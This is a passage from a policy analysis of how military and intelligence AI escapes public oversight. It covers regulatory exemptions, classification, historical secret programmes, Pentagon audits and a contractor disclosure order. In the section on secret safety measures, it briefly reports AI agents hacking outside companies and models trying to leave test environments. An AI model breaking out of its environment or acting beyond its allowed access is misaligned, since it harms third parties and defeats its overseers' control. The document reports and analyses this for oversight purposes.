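In the EU, the company has to document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk, so the company must also test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the company has an army contract, because the public can still buy the model.

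These duties offer less protection the more the army's version differs from the public one. For example, the company might remove the model's refusals to discuss weapons or train it further on secret data. The earlier safety tests would then have covered a different version, and the army or the company would decide whether to repeat them. If the army connected the model to a weapon, the weapon would need a legal review, but the review would not have to examine how the company trained the model.

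A model built only for the army would escape much more regulation. The EU's AI Act would exempt the finished product. The company could argue that the model itself is also exempt, because member states control their own national security. A regulator could reply that the exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only systems and that selling a model to a ministry still puts it on the market. A court would have to decide. If the army trained the model in its own laboratory and never sold it, the case for EU regulation would be even weaker, because the Act also excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market.

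China's generative AI measures would not apply to a model that only the army uses. Building a model only for the army would change less in the United States, because no comprehensive federal law regulates how civilian models are trained. A company that did this would mainly escape state laws and the scrutiny that comes with selling to the public.

Laws exempt much of the military use of AI, but they exempt training only when the developer gives up selling to the public or is the state itself. Few companies have reason to give up public sales for contracts as small as the Pentagon's.

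National security law can also restrict civilian models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Commerce Department required Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The order, prompted by concerns about cyberattacks, included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Security agencies usually cite national security to avoid civilian rules, but here the government cited it to impose a binding order on a private developer.

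### Arguments for and against the exemptions

Supporters of exemptions argue that if an army had to publish a system's tests and weaknesses, an enemy could learn how to deceive it. They also want speed. The White House memorandum blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says that competitors continued to develop military AI. Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a system. Supporters add that armies already have military law and a chain of command, so a second set of rules could leave officers unsure which to follow.

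The EU also had a legal reason for its exemption. Its founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union had limited power to regulate it. Leaders who wanted no limits at all would have welcomed the exemption, but leaders without that motive also had a reason to accept it.

Critics reply that existing law depends on facts that AI can obscure. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an "approval button alone" does not demonstrate control. An officer who approves dozens of recommendations may have too little time or information to notice a mistake. Military Times also quotes Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA as saying that the US military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. Even if the laws of war forbid an attack, investigators can't work out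 who or what caused it without records.

Binding law can also fail if an agency neglects it. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre on preventing civilian harm. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the broader programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

Secrecy and the need for speed are weaker reasons than they seem for having no outside rules. Inspectors with security clearances could inspect secret systems. The need for speed can justify a deadline, and even Hegseth's memo shortens legal reviews without abolishing them. Under Britain's data protection law, a minister can certify that national security requires an exemption, but a person whom the certificate directly affects can challenge it before a tribunal. The challenge may be difficult, but it allows someone outside the government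 to review the minister's decision.

### What the UN weapons conference decided

A treaty could set limits on military AI that no single government could undo for the others. The most advanced talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have sometimes accepted a ban before armies had used a weapon widely, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

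The convention's 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had prepared elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to order one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

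On 21 November, after all-night talks, the conference gave the experts two more years to write an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, noting that 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

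Nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty in Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings.

The three governments may oppose a treaty because leaders refuse limits they can avoid. They may also fear that rivals would sign and then cheat, which would be hard to detect because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software. Many of the states in favour have few advanced weapons to give up. Even a strong protocol would bind only the states that joined it. It would govern how weapons select and attack targets, so companies could still train general models, and armies could still use them for intelligence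 and planning.

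## What past secret programmes show about oversight

Legislators, courts and voters can restrain a programme only if they know about it. Governments hide programmes from them mainly through classification, under which people can lose their jobs or go to prison for sharing certain information.

### Who can make information secret

American classification rests mostly on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in March 1940, citing a 1938 law on the security of military bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* finds no sign in the law's legislative history that Congress expected him to use it this way. Congress later passed a statute to protect nuclear weapons secrets.

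The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still in force in August 2025, allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power to classify information. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons, intelligence activities or technology related to national security. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. A model that a company trains for its own customers normally fails this last condition, but a version built for the Pentagon can meet it.

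In fiscal 2011, 2,362 officials had the authority to decide that information should be classified, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Many more people mark new documents as classified, because anyone who copies or summarises a classified document has to carry its markings over.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the people who enforce this rule also work for the executive branch. Appeals go to a panel of officials from departments such as Defense and Justice, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small office in the National Archives, inspects the agencies. In fiscal 2024 it reviewed nine of the manuals that tell staff what to classify and found faults in eight, according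 to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Some faults were formal, such as a missing signature, but three manuals gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left the decision to the reader.

Even people with the right clearance can't see information in a special access programme unless they are on a short list. Unless the president decides otherwise, only six senior officials or their deputies can create such a programme. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules wouldn't protect it. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency can let in the director of the inspecting office but exclude the director's staff. By law the Pentagon must report its special access programmes to the defence committees in Congress, but the defence secretary can limit some reports to each committee's chair and senior minority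 member.

### Secret budgets and the members who hear about them

Secret programmes still need money from Congress. The published spending law gives broad headings, and a classified annex lists the details. The government publishes a yearly total for intelligence spending but doesn't break it down. Catie Edmondson, who covers spending bills for the New York Times, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she always wonders whether she has missed something behind a vague phrase.

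The president normally has to tell both congressional intelligence committees about covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. In extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only eight members of Congress instead of the full committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, as the service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* explains.

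For other sensitive intelligence work, often data collection, officials may brief only the four committee leaders, a practice based on custom rather than statute. Nobody takes notes or keeps any other written record of these briefings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). A member who can't take notes or consult an expert will struggle to judge whether a technical programme works or is legal.

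### Four programmes compared

The comparison covers the Manhattan Project and three later programmes: Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons; the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records by the US National Security Agency (NSA); and Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching personal data.

| Programme and start | Who knew | Who paid | What exposed or ended it | How long it took |
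|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Senior officials, a few members of Congress and Soviet spies | Congress, mostly without knowing | The government announced it after bombing Hiroshima | About 3 years |
| Biopreparat, 1974 | Soviet leaders; most staff knew only their own part | The Soviet state | A defector in 1989 and a Russian admission in 1992 | 15 years to the defection, 18 to the admission |
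| NSA telephone records, 2001 | The White House, intelligence committees, phone companies and a closed court | Congress, through the secret intelligence budget | A leak in 2013 and a law in 2015 | Almost 12 years to the leak, 14 to the end of bulk collection |
| Total Information Awareness, 2002 | Anyone who followed the Pentagon's research plans | Congress, through a published research budget | Press reports in 2002; Congress cut the money in 2003 | 10 months to the outcry, 20 to the cut |

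**The Manhattan Project.** Officials at first paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army's engineers. In 1944 they needed more, and congressional leaders hid $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson says only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. She found no questions about the item in the floor debates of either chamber.

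A memo by Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, suggests that the Manhattan Project was a little less secret. Officials had mentioned it "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions and explained that it accounted for some of the large sums. Members had also heard a good deal about it from constituents. Because more than 100,000 people worked on the project, its existence was harder to hide than its purpose.

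Two members of Congress came close to finding out more. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste at his own expense, kept asking to visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and eventually did in 1945. Senator Harry Truman, who also investigated waste, dropped his questions when the war secretary asked for his trust, and learned what the project was only when he became president.

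Secrecy made it easier for General Leslie Groves to direct the Manhattan Project. He could count on funding as long as the White House supported him, and he could make decisions with little regard for normal political considerations, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The atomic bomb project's secrecy worked less well against spies than against Congress. Aftergood (2014) reports in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. According to Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, the officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 were wrong to believe that they had kept any substantial information from foreign agents. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, among others, passed details of the bomb to Moscow, so the Soviet leadership knew more about the project than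 almost anyone in Congress.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. Two years later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Its laboratories also secretly worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet public had no independent courts or press to turn to.

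One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, part of the wider weapons effort, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments got a detailed account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They then pressed Soviet leaders in private, so the Western public wasn't told either. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the weapons programme had continued despite the treaty.

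Many Biopreparat scientists believed that the United States was cheating too. It had in fact given up its offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union couldn't verify this. The case is therefore as consistent with the security dilemma as with leaders' pursuit of power.

**The NSA's telephone records.** In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect telephone records without a court order. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. From May 2006 a closed court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved the collection. Its judges normally heard only the government's side, and they accepted that a law on records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation could cover the records of nearly everyone's calls.

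USA Today reported in the same month that the NSA was collecting tens of millions of people's call records. The government didn't confirm it, and the collection continued. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the details as a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law. He couldn't explain further without revealing secrets. In June 2013 newspapers published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

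Closed oversight restrained the programme somewhat. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the required legal test. For several months the court made the agency seek approval for individual searches, but it didn't question the programme's legal basis. An ordinary federal appeals court, which heard both sides in public after the leak, ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised bulk collection. Congress voted to end the practice the following month.

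Through its Total Information Awareness programme, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to develop software that could search travel, payment and medical records for signs of a terrorist plot. It described the programme openly. Newspapers drew national attention to it in November 2002, and many people objected to the breadth of the data and to the programme's director, John Poindexter, whose convictions over the Iran-Contra arms scandal of the 1980s had been overturned on appeal. Congress restricted the programme in February 2003 and ended its funding that September.

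A classified annex to the same spending law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the National Journal reported that at least two parts had moved, under new names, to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. Voters and legislators had been able to stop the publicly visible part of the programme, so an official who wanted to protect a later one might conclude that DARPA had published too much.

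### The programmes missing from the comparison

Secret programmes that stayed secret can't appear in this comparison, because nobody outside them knows they exist. The comparison therefore makes exposure look more likely than it is, and secrets look shorter-lived than they are. If governments ran 100 secret programmes and historians learned of 20, every programme in the history books would have been exposed, even though 80 had stayed secret.

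The bias also probably leaves small, well-run programmes underrepresented among the known ones, because large or scandalous programmes give more people the chance or motive to talk. But large programmes can also stay secret for decades. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and most of the public learned what they had done only in the 1970s.

These cases show that a legislature may pay for a weapon without knowing it and that a closed court may approve something an open court later rejects. Congress stopped only one of the four programmes within two years, Total Information Awareness, which was never fully secret. Four selected cases can't show how often secrets come out.

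### What secrecy costs the state

A leader who hides a technology from rivals also hides it from people who could improve it. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures this effect using American patent applications from the Second World War. From July 1940, the patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors couldn't appeal, and they could be imprisoned for two years if they disobeyed. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In the peak year for radar, 61% of the radar applications that later became patents were under secrecy orders. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

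Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in archives and matched them with records of almost 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, many of which stayed secret after the war.

To find the effect on firms, he compared how likely each was to patent in a given field before and after the war. All the firms and other patent holders he compared had received at least one secrecy order in the field, but the share of their wartime applications that became secret varied. The table shows how much the chance of patenting in the field changed, compared with 1930–34, as that share rose from none to all.

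| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without a wartime government research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| With a wartime government research contract | +12 (not significant) | +9 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |

Secrecy drove many smaller firms out of a field for a decade or more, while firms with the government as a customer showed no clear loss. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real cut in research is more likely, because large firms would have been the quickest to switch to trade secrets, but they reacted less than smaller firms did.

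He also examined whether secrecy delayed other people's inventions. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 only for months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year. Among patent holders without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from inventions that followed within three or four years, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

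Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The patent secrecy orders largely achieved their purpose. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. This test measures only what people published, so it can't show what spies had learned.

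Gross couldn't determine how the secrecy orders affected American innovation as a whole. The fields with the most orders were growing fast both before and after the war, and there were no similar fields without orders to compare them with.

A leader who wants the best AI therefore has a selfish reason to limit secrecy. But the biggest AI companies resemble the large contractors in the study more than the small inventors who gave up, so a secret project built around them might hold back the state's AI development much less than the study's averages imply. Start-ups and university researchers would probably lose the most. Secrecy orders on patents would do little to hide a frontier model, because AI companies protect their models mainly by not publishing them. The patent office can still issue such orders under a 1951 law, but it issued only 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every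 5,000 applications.

### Whether a state could hide frontier AI

Companies train frontier models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide. *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory, describes a site in Nebraska with computing power equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site cost an estimated $9 billion, and its computers can draw 237 megawatts. Epoch AI worked out these figures from satellite images, regulatory filings, the cooling equipment and what is known about the chips.

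In the 1940s, a fence and a guard could keep Engel out of Oak Ridge. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton University that commercial satellites today could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images to help verify future international agreements on AI.

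Estimates of a site's power based on images of its cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn, the technology site TechSpot reports. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that outsiders are less likely to notice data centres below 100 megawatts, and that many small ones could add up to a lot of computing power. A government could avoid building a conspicuous site by splitting a training run between small ones, though this is harder than using one site.

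It is even harder to tell who uses a data centre. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". AI companies often rent computers from cloud providers, sometimes under secret arrangements. A government could train a secret model in a well-known commercial data centre, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Biopreparat was similarly hard to detect because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

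Chip orders and power supplies might also reveal the project. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an order for 200,000 would be hard to hide. But a government could order through a cloud company that already buys that many, and China could use more of its own chips, which outsiders know less about. A large site also needs new power lines or its own generators. Building on a military base can keep some of the paperwork from the public, but people could still see the generators.

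Frontier AI also depends on a fairly small group of researchers who move between companies and know one another. If dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, their colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But AI companies already publish much less than they used to, so silence is a weaker clue now. Most workers at a data centre also don't need to know what its computers are training.

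A new Manhattan Project for AI, like the one a congressional commission has proposed, would therefore be harder to hide than the original if it needed its own giant data centre. A secret training run on a contractor's existing machines would be easier to hide, though the contractor's staff could still leak it.

A government can hide how it uses a model more easily than it can hide the model's training. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips for months, but a few dozen chips or fewer can run a copy of the finished model in an ordinary secure server room. The NSA's telephone programme had no distinctive building that a satellite could have spotted, and most of what the public learned about it came from someone with access to the documents.

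To escape public control, a secret AI project would also need to stay hidden for less time than the older programmes did. Companies replace their best models within months, so even the three years that the Manhattan Project stayed secret would cover several generations. Citizens who learned of a system that late would probably be debating one that the government had already replaced.

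## Who oversees military and intelligence AI now

Military AI is hard to oversee because of both secrecy and the technology itself. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes an AI system as a black box because even its developers often can't explain how it reached a particular answer. The secrecy that surrounds national security work forms a second box around it.

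Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to pick out likely smugglers from shipping records. In an older secret programme, an inspector with a clearance could ask an analyst why a certain ship was on the list. Now the analyst may know only that the model gave the ship a high score, so an inspector who is cleared to see the programme may still not learn why the model flagged the ship.

Deeks expects the usual overseers to struggle with military and intelligence AI. Courts rarely hear national security cases, and when they do, judges tend to defer to the executive. Members of Congress can demand answers, but few have the technical knowledge or the staff to know what to ask. Inspectors general and agency lawyers see more, but they also need engineers to help them understand it.

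She sees more promise in a statute, modelled on the covert action law, that would require senior officials to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress. She also looks to outsiders with some leverage. AI companies can refuse certain uses of their models, and allied governments can refuse to share intelligence with an agency whose systems they distrust.

Oversight modeled on the rules for covert action would at least make a named official responsible for each risky system. But Congress would be notified in secret, so the public would be shut out, and the process would share the weaknesses of existing briefings, where members can't take notes. Companies and allies have their own interests, and American voters can't remove either.

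The inner box is also less closed than its name implies, because a tester can measure how often a model is wrong without understanding its reasoning. The tester gives the model thousands of cases with known answers, including some that an enemy might use to fool it, and counts the mistakes. This requires skilled people, time and access to the system, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the number of people who do this work.

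### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The most detailed recent account of how the Pentagon checks its own AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of 14 October 2026. The auditors measured the department against its own policy, called Responsible AI. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A memo of May 2021 added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

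- clear responsibility for oversight
- testing and real-time monitoring, so that troops can trust a system
- attention to risk from a system's design to its retirement
- formal requirements that reflect the principles
- cooperation with allies, companies and universities
- a trained workforce

A plan issued in 2022 divided this work into 64 efforts. According to Pentagon records, 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026, though an incomplete effort may be nearly finished or barely begun. The division in charge of Responsible AI had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

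The council that coordinates the policy across the Pentagon didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the Pentagon had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter requiring it to continue.

The wider AI office also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, an arrangement meant to create an "empowered" official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology.

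### Ten projects out of 378

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The projects included AI agents and target-recognition software. The table summarises the answers.

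| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said the project had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |
| Oversight bodies, set up or begun in written guidance | 9 of 10 |
| Oversight activities, set up or begun in written guidance | 7 of 10 |

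Engineers and contractors rely on requirements to know what a system has to do. If the requirements don't say that operators must be able to monitor a target-recognition system, its supplier has no duty to make monitoring possible. The four projects without matching requirements could still be safe, but their safety would depend on people doing more than the documents required.

The answers about risk are harder to interpret. A team may have found risks because it looked carefully, so the four teams that reported none don't necessarily have safer projects. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not yet know who would monitor the system.

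The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that the ten projects it selected can't represent them all. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). The survey can therefore show that certain gaps exist, but not how common they are.

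The officials were also reporting on their own work, which gave them a reason to make it look good. Admissions such as "don't know" are therefore more believable than claims that a team had begun to set up oversight. To confirm those claims, an auditor would have to inspect the systems and their test records.

The survey is also a poor guide to how the Pentagon oversees the frontier models it uses now. Officials answered between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil and before eight companies agreed to put AI on its classified networks. Citizens read the results more than a year later.

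Two of the written replies fit Deeks's argument closely. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive work is done. The Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Part of the inner box is therefore commercial secrecy, which a buyer could reduce by requiring access in the contract.

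The Pentagon told GAO that it agreed with both recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October and didn't tell reporters when it would. Defense Secretary Hegseth had said in a January speech at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The strategy he issued that month also changed the meaning of the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy. Under the policy, the Pentagon should now use models without company usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. A future audit could therefore find that the Pentagon complies with the policy, even though the policy protects less than it did in 2021.

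### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The services carry out most of the tests. The office reviews their plans, then reports on the results to the defense secretary and Congress. It is one of the few bodies outside an AI weapon's programme that can examine the AI itself.

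In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The original reorganisation plan cut the office's budget by almost 80%, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

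Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that Hegseth argued the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save $300 million a year. He later told an audience of officers and executives that he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in combat. This is a serious argument, since soldiers can also die because a useful weapon arrived too late, but the military needs the tests to find out whether a weapon is useful.

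*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) reviews the cuts. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw had barely changed for several years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The remaining staff told GAO that each of them was responsible for more programmes, often in fields they didn't know well.

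The office already had limited oversight of the fast-track programmes that the Pentagon uses to get new technology to troops quickly. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies, a category that usually includes AI. New units for cyber and space weapons, by contrast, grew faster than most of the office.

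GAO warned of a higher chance that weapons reach troops with undiscovered faults. It reported no case of this happening, and its figures do not separate AI from other weapons. The case shows more clearly how far a leader can weaken a check without repealing the law behind it. The statute still requires the testing office to exist, but the secretary can decide how many people work there. Congress also ordered the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

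### Safety measures the public can't read

The Pentagon's audits and tests concern how the government uses AI, but a White House effort relates more closely to how companies develop it. Defense One reported in August 2026 that the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures, weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*). Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", and companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

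Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If a company published exactly how it detects an AI agent trying to leave its test environment, attackers could use the description, and so might a later model that found it online. But a government could keep those details secret and still publish what each company has promised, by when, and whether it has kept the promise. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the secret measures are stricter than the safety frameworks the companies already publish.

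The contracts make the arrangement hard to assess. A company that fears losing federal business has a reason to keep even an informal promise to the White House, but also a reason to suggest promises that require little of it. Officials who want its models quickly may not ask for stricter ones.

This supports the secrecy premise for the state as regulator, because the public couldn't see how the government was dealing with a danger in private development. It doesn't show that officials wanted to escape oversight. In the weeks after an attack, a government might work in private just to avoid revealing weaknesses that companies haven't fixed yet.

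### The order on contractors and Congress

When an agency withholds information, Congress can ask the agency's suppliers for it. President Trump made this harder by signing Executive Order 14438 on 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes the order's stated policy of "preventing and prohibiting uncoordinated disclosures of information pursuant to congressional requests".

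It works as follows.

1. A contractor that receives a request from Congress about its work or communications with the executive branch must immediately notify the White House and the agency it works for. This includes requests that were already pending.
2. The agency coordinates a response with the White House and the contractor.
3. If the White House or the agency decides that executive privilege protects certain communications, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold them. Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to keep some internal discussions from Congress and the courts.
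4. If the contractor disobeys, the agency must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

The duties extend to subcontractors, and the White House budget office is to write detailed guidance, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). The order covers tens of thousands of businesses and doesn't explain how the White House will decide what is privileged, according to Head Topics' *Trump Orders Federal Contractors to Consult White House on Congressional Inquiries*.

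In the order's preamble, the White House presents it as a defence against lawmakers who have been "harassing private companies", according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege, and the government has a reasonable interest in whether a supplier gives Congress advice that an agency could lawfully have withheld. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful".

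The order applies to AI companies because they are contractors. If a House committee asked a company for its emails with the Pentagon about a model that made mistakes on a classified network, the company would have to warn the White House, which could claim privilege over the emails. A privilege claim would be much weaker for safety tests that the company ran on its public model before any agency bought it, since those aren't discussions within the executive branch. But a company afraid of losing its contracts might withhold more than the order requires.

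This pressure would affect some companies more than others. The largest technology companies earn most of their money elsewhere and could survive losing a Pentagon contract, but a start-up that builds AI only for the armed forces might not. Obeying the White House is also risky, because Congress can subpoena a company and pursue it for contempt if it refuses to comply. Courts may eventually have to decide which of the two the company must obey, but a delay of a year or two would often be enough to keep a congressional committee from learning about a model while the military still uses it.

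The contractor order is stronger evidence about motive than most of the administration's AI policies. The stated purpose of the cuts to the testing office was speed, but the contractor order doesn't speed up the delivery of any weapon. It mainly gives the president more control over what Congress learns. However, the order isn't specific to AI, and its timing suggests that the president was preparing for many kinds of investigations.

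### Where scrutiny still works

Most of these problems are public because official oversight exposed them. Senate committees requested both of GAO's reviews, and one request came in 2025 from a committee that the president's party controlled. The Pentagon's inspector general has also published criticism, including findings on the neglected programme to prevent civilian harm, although Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025.

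Some inspections become public despite secrecy. The inspector general released a redacted version of its evaluation of how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI. By then, the office had carried out one of the two recommendations and was addressing the other.

Audits have a mixed record of changing what the Pentagon does. After an earlier review, GAO recommended a fuller AI strategy, and the Pentagon issued one in November 2023 that satisfied GAO. After another review, GAO recommended a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and provided a plan in August 2024, but as of September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing more. GAO can't compel an agency to act, so in October it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier advice.

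The public has less information about intelligence agencies. GAO's survey didn't include the CIA or the NSA, and the congressional committees that oversee them work mostly in secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, published a critical report on the NSA's telephone programme in 2014. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

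Some members of Congress want firmer duties. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies had put the adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reported. In October Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million:

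- tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how the company protects them
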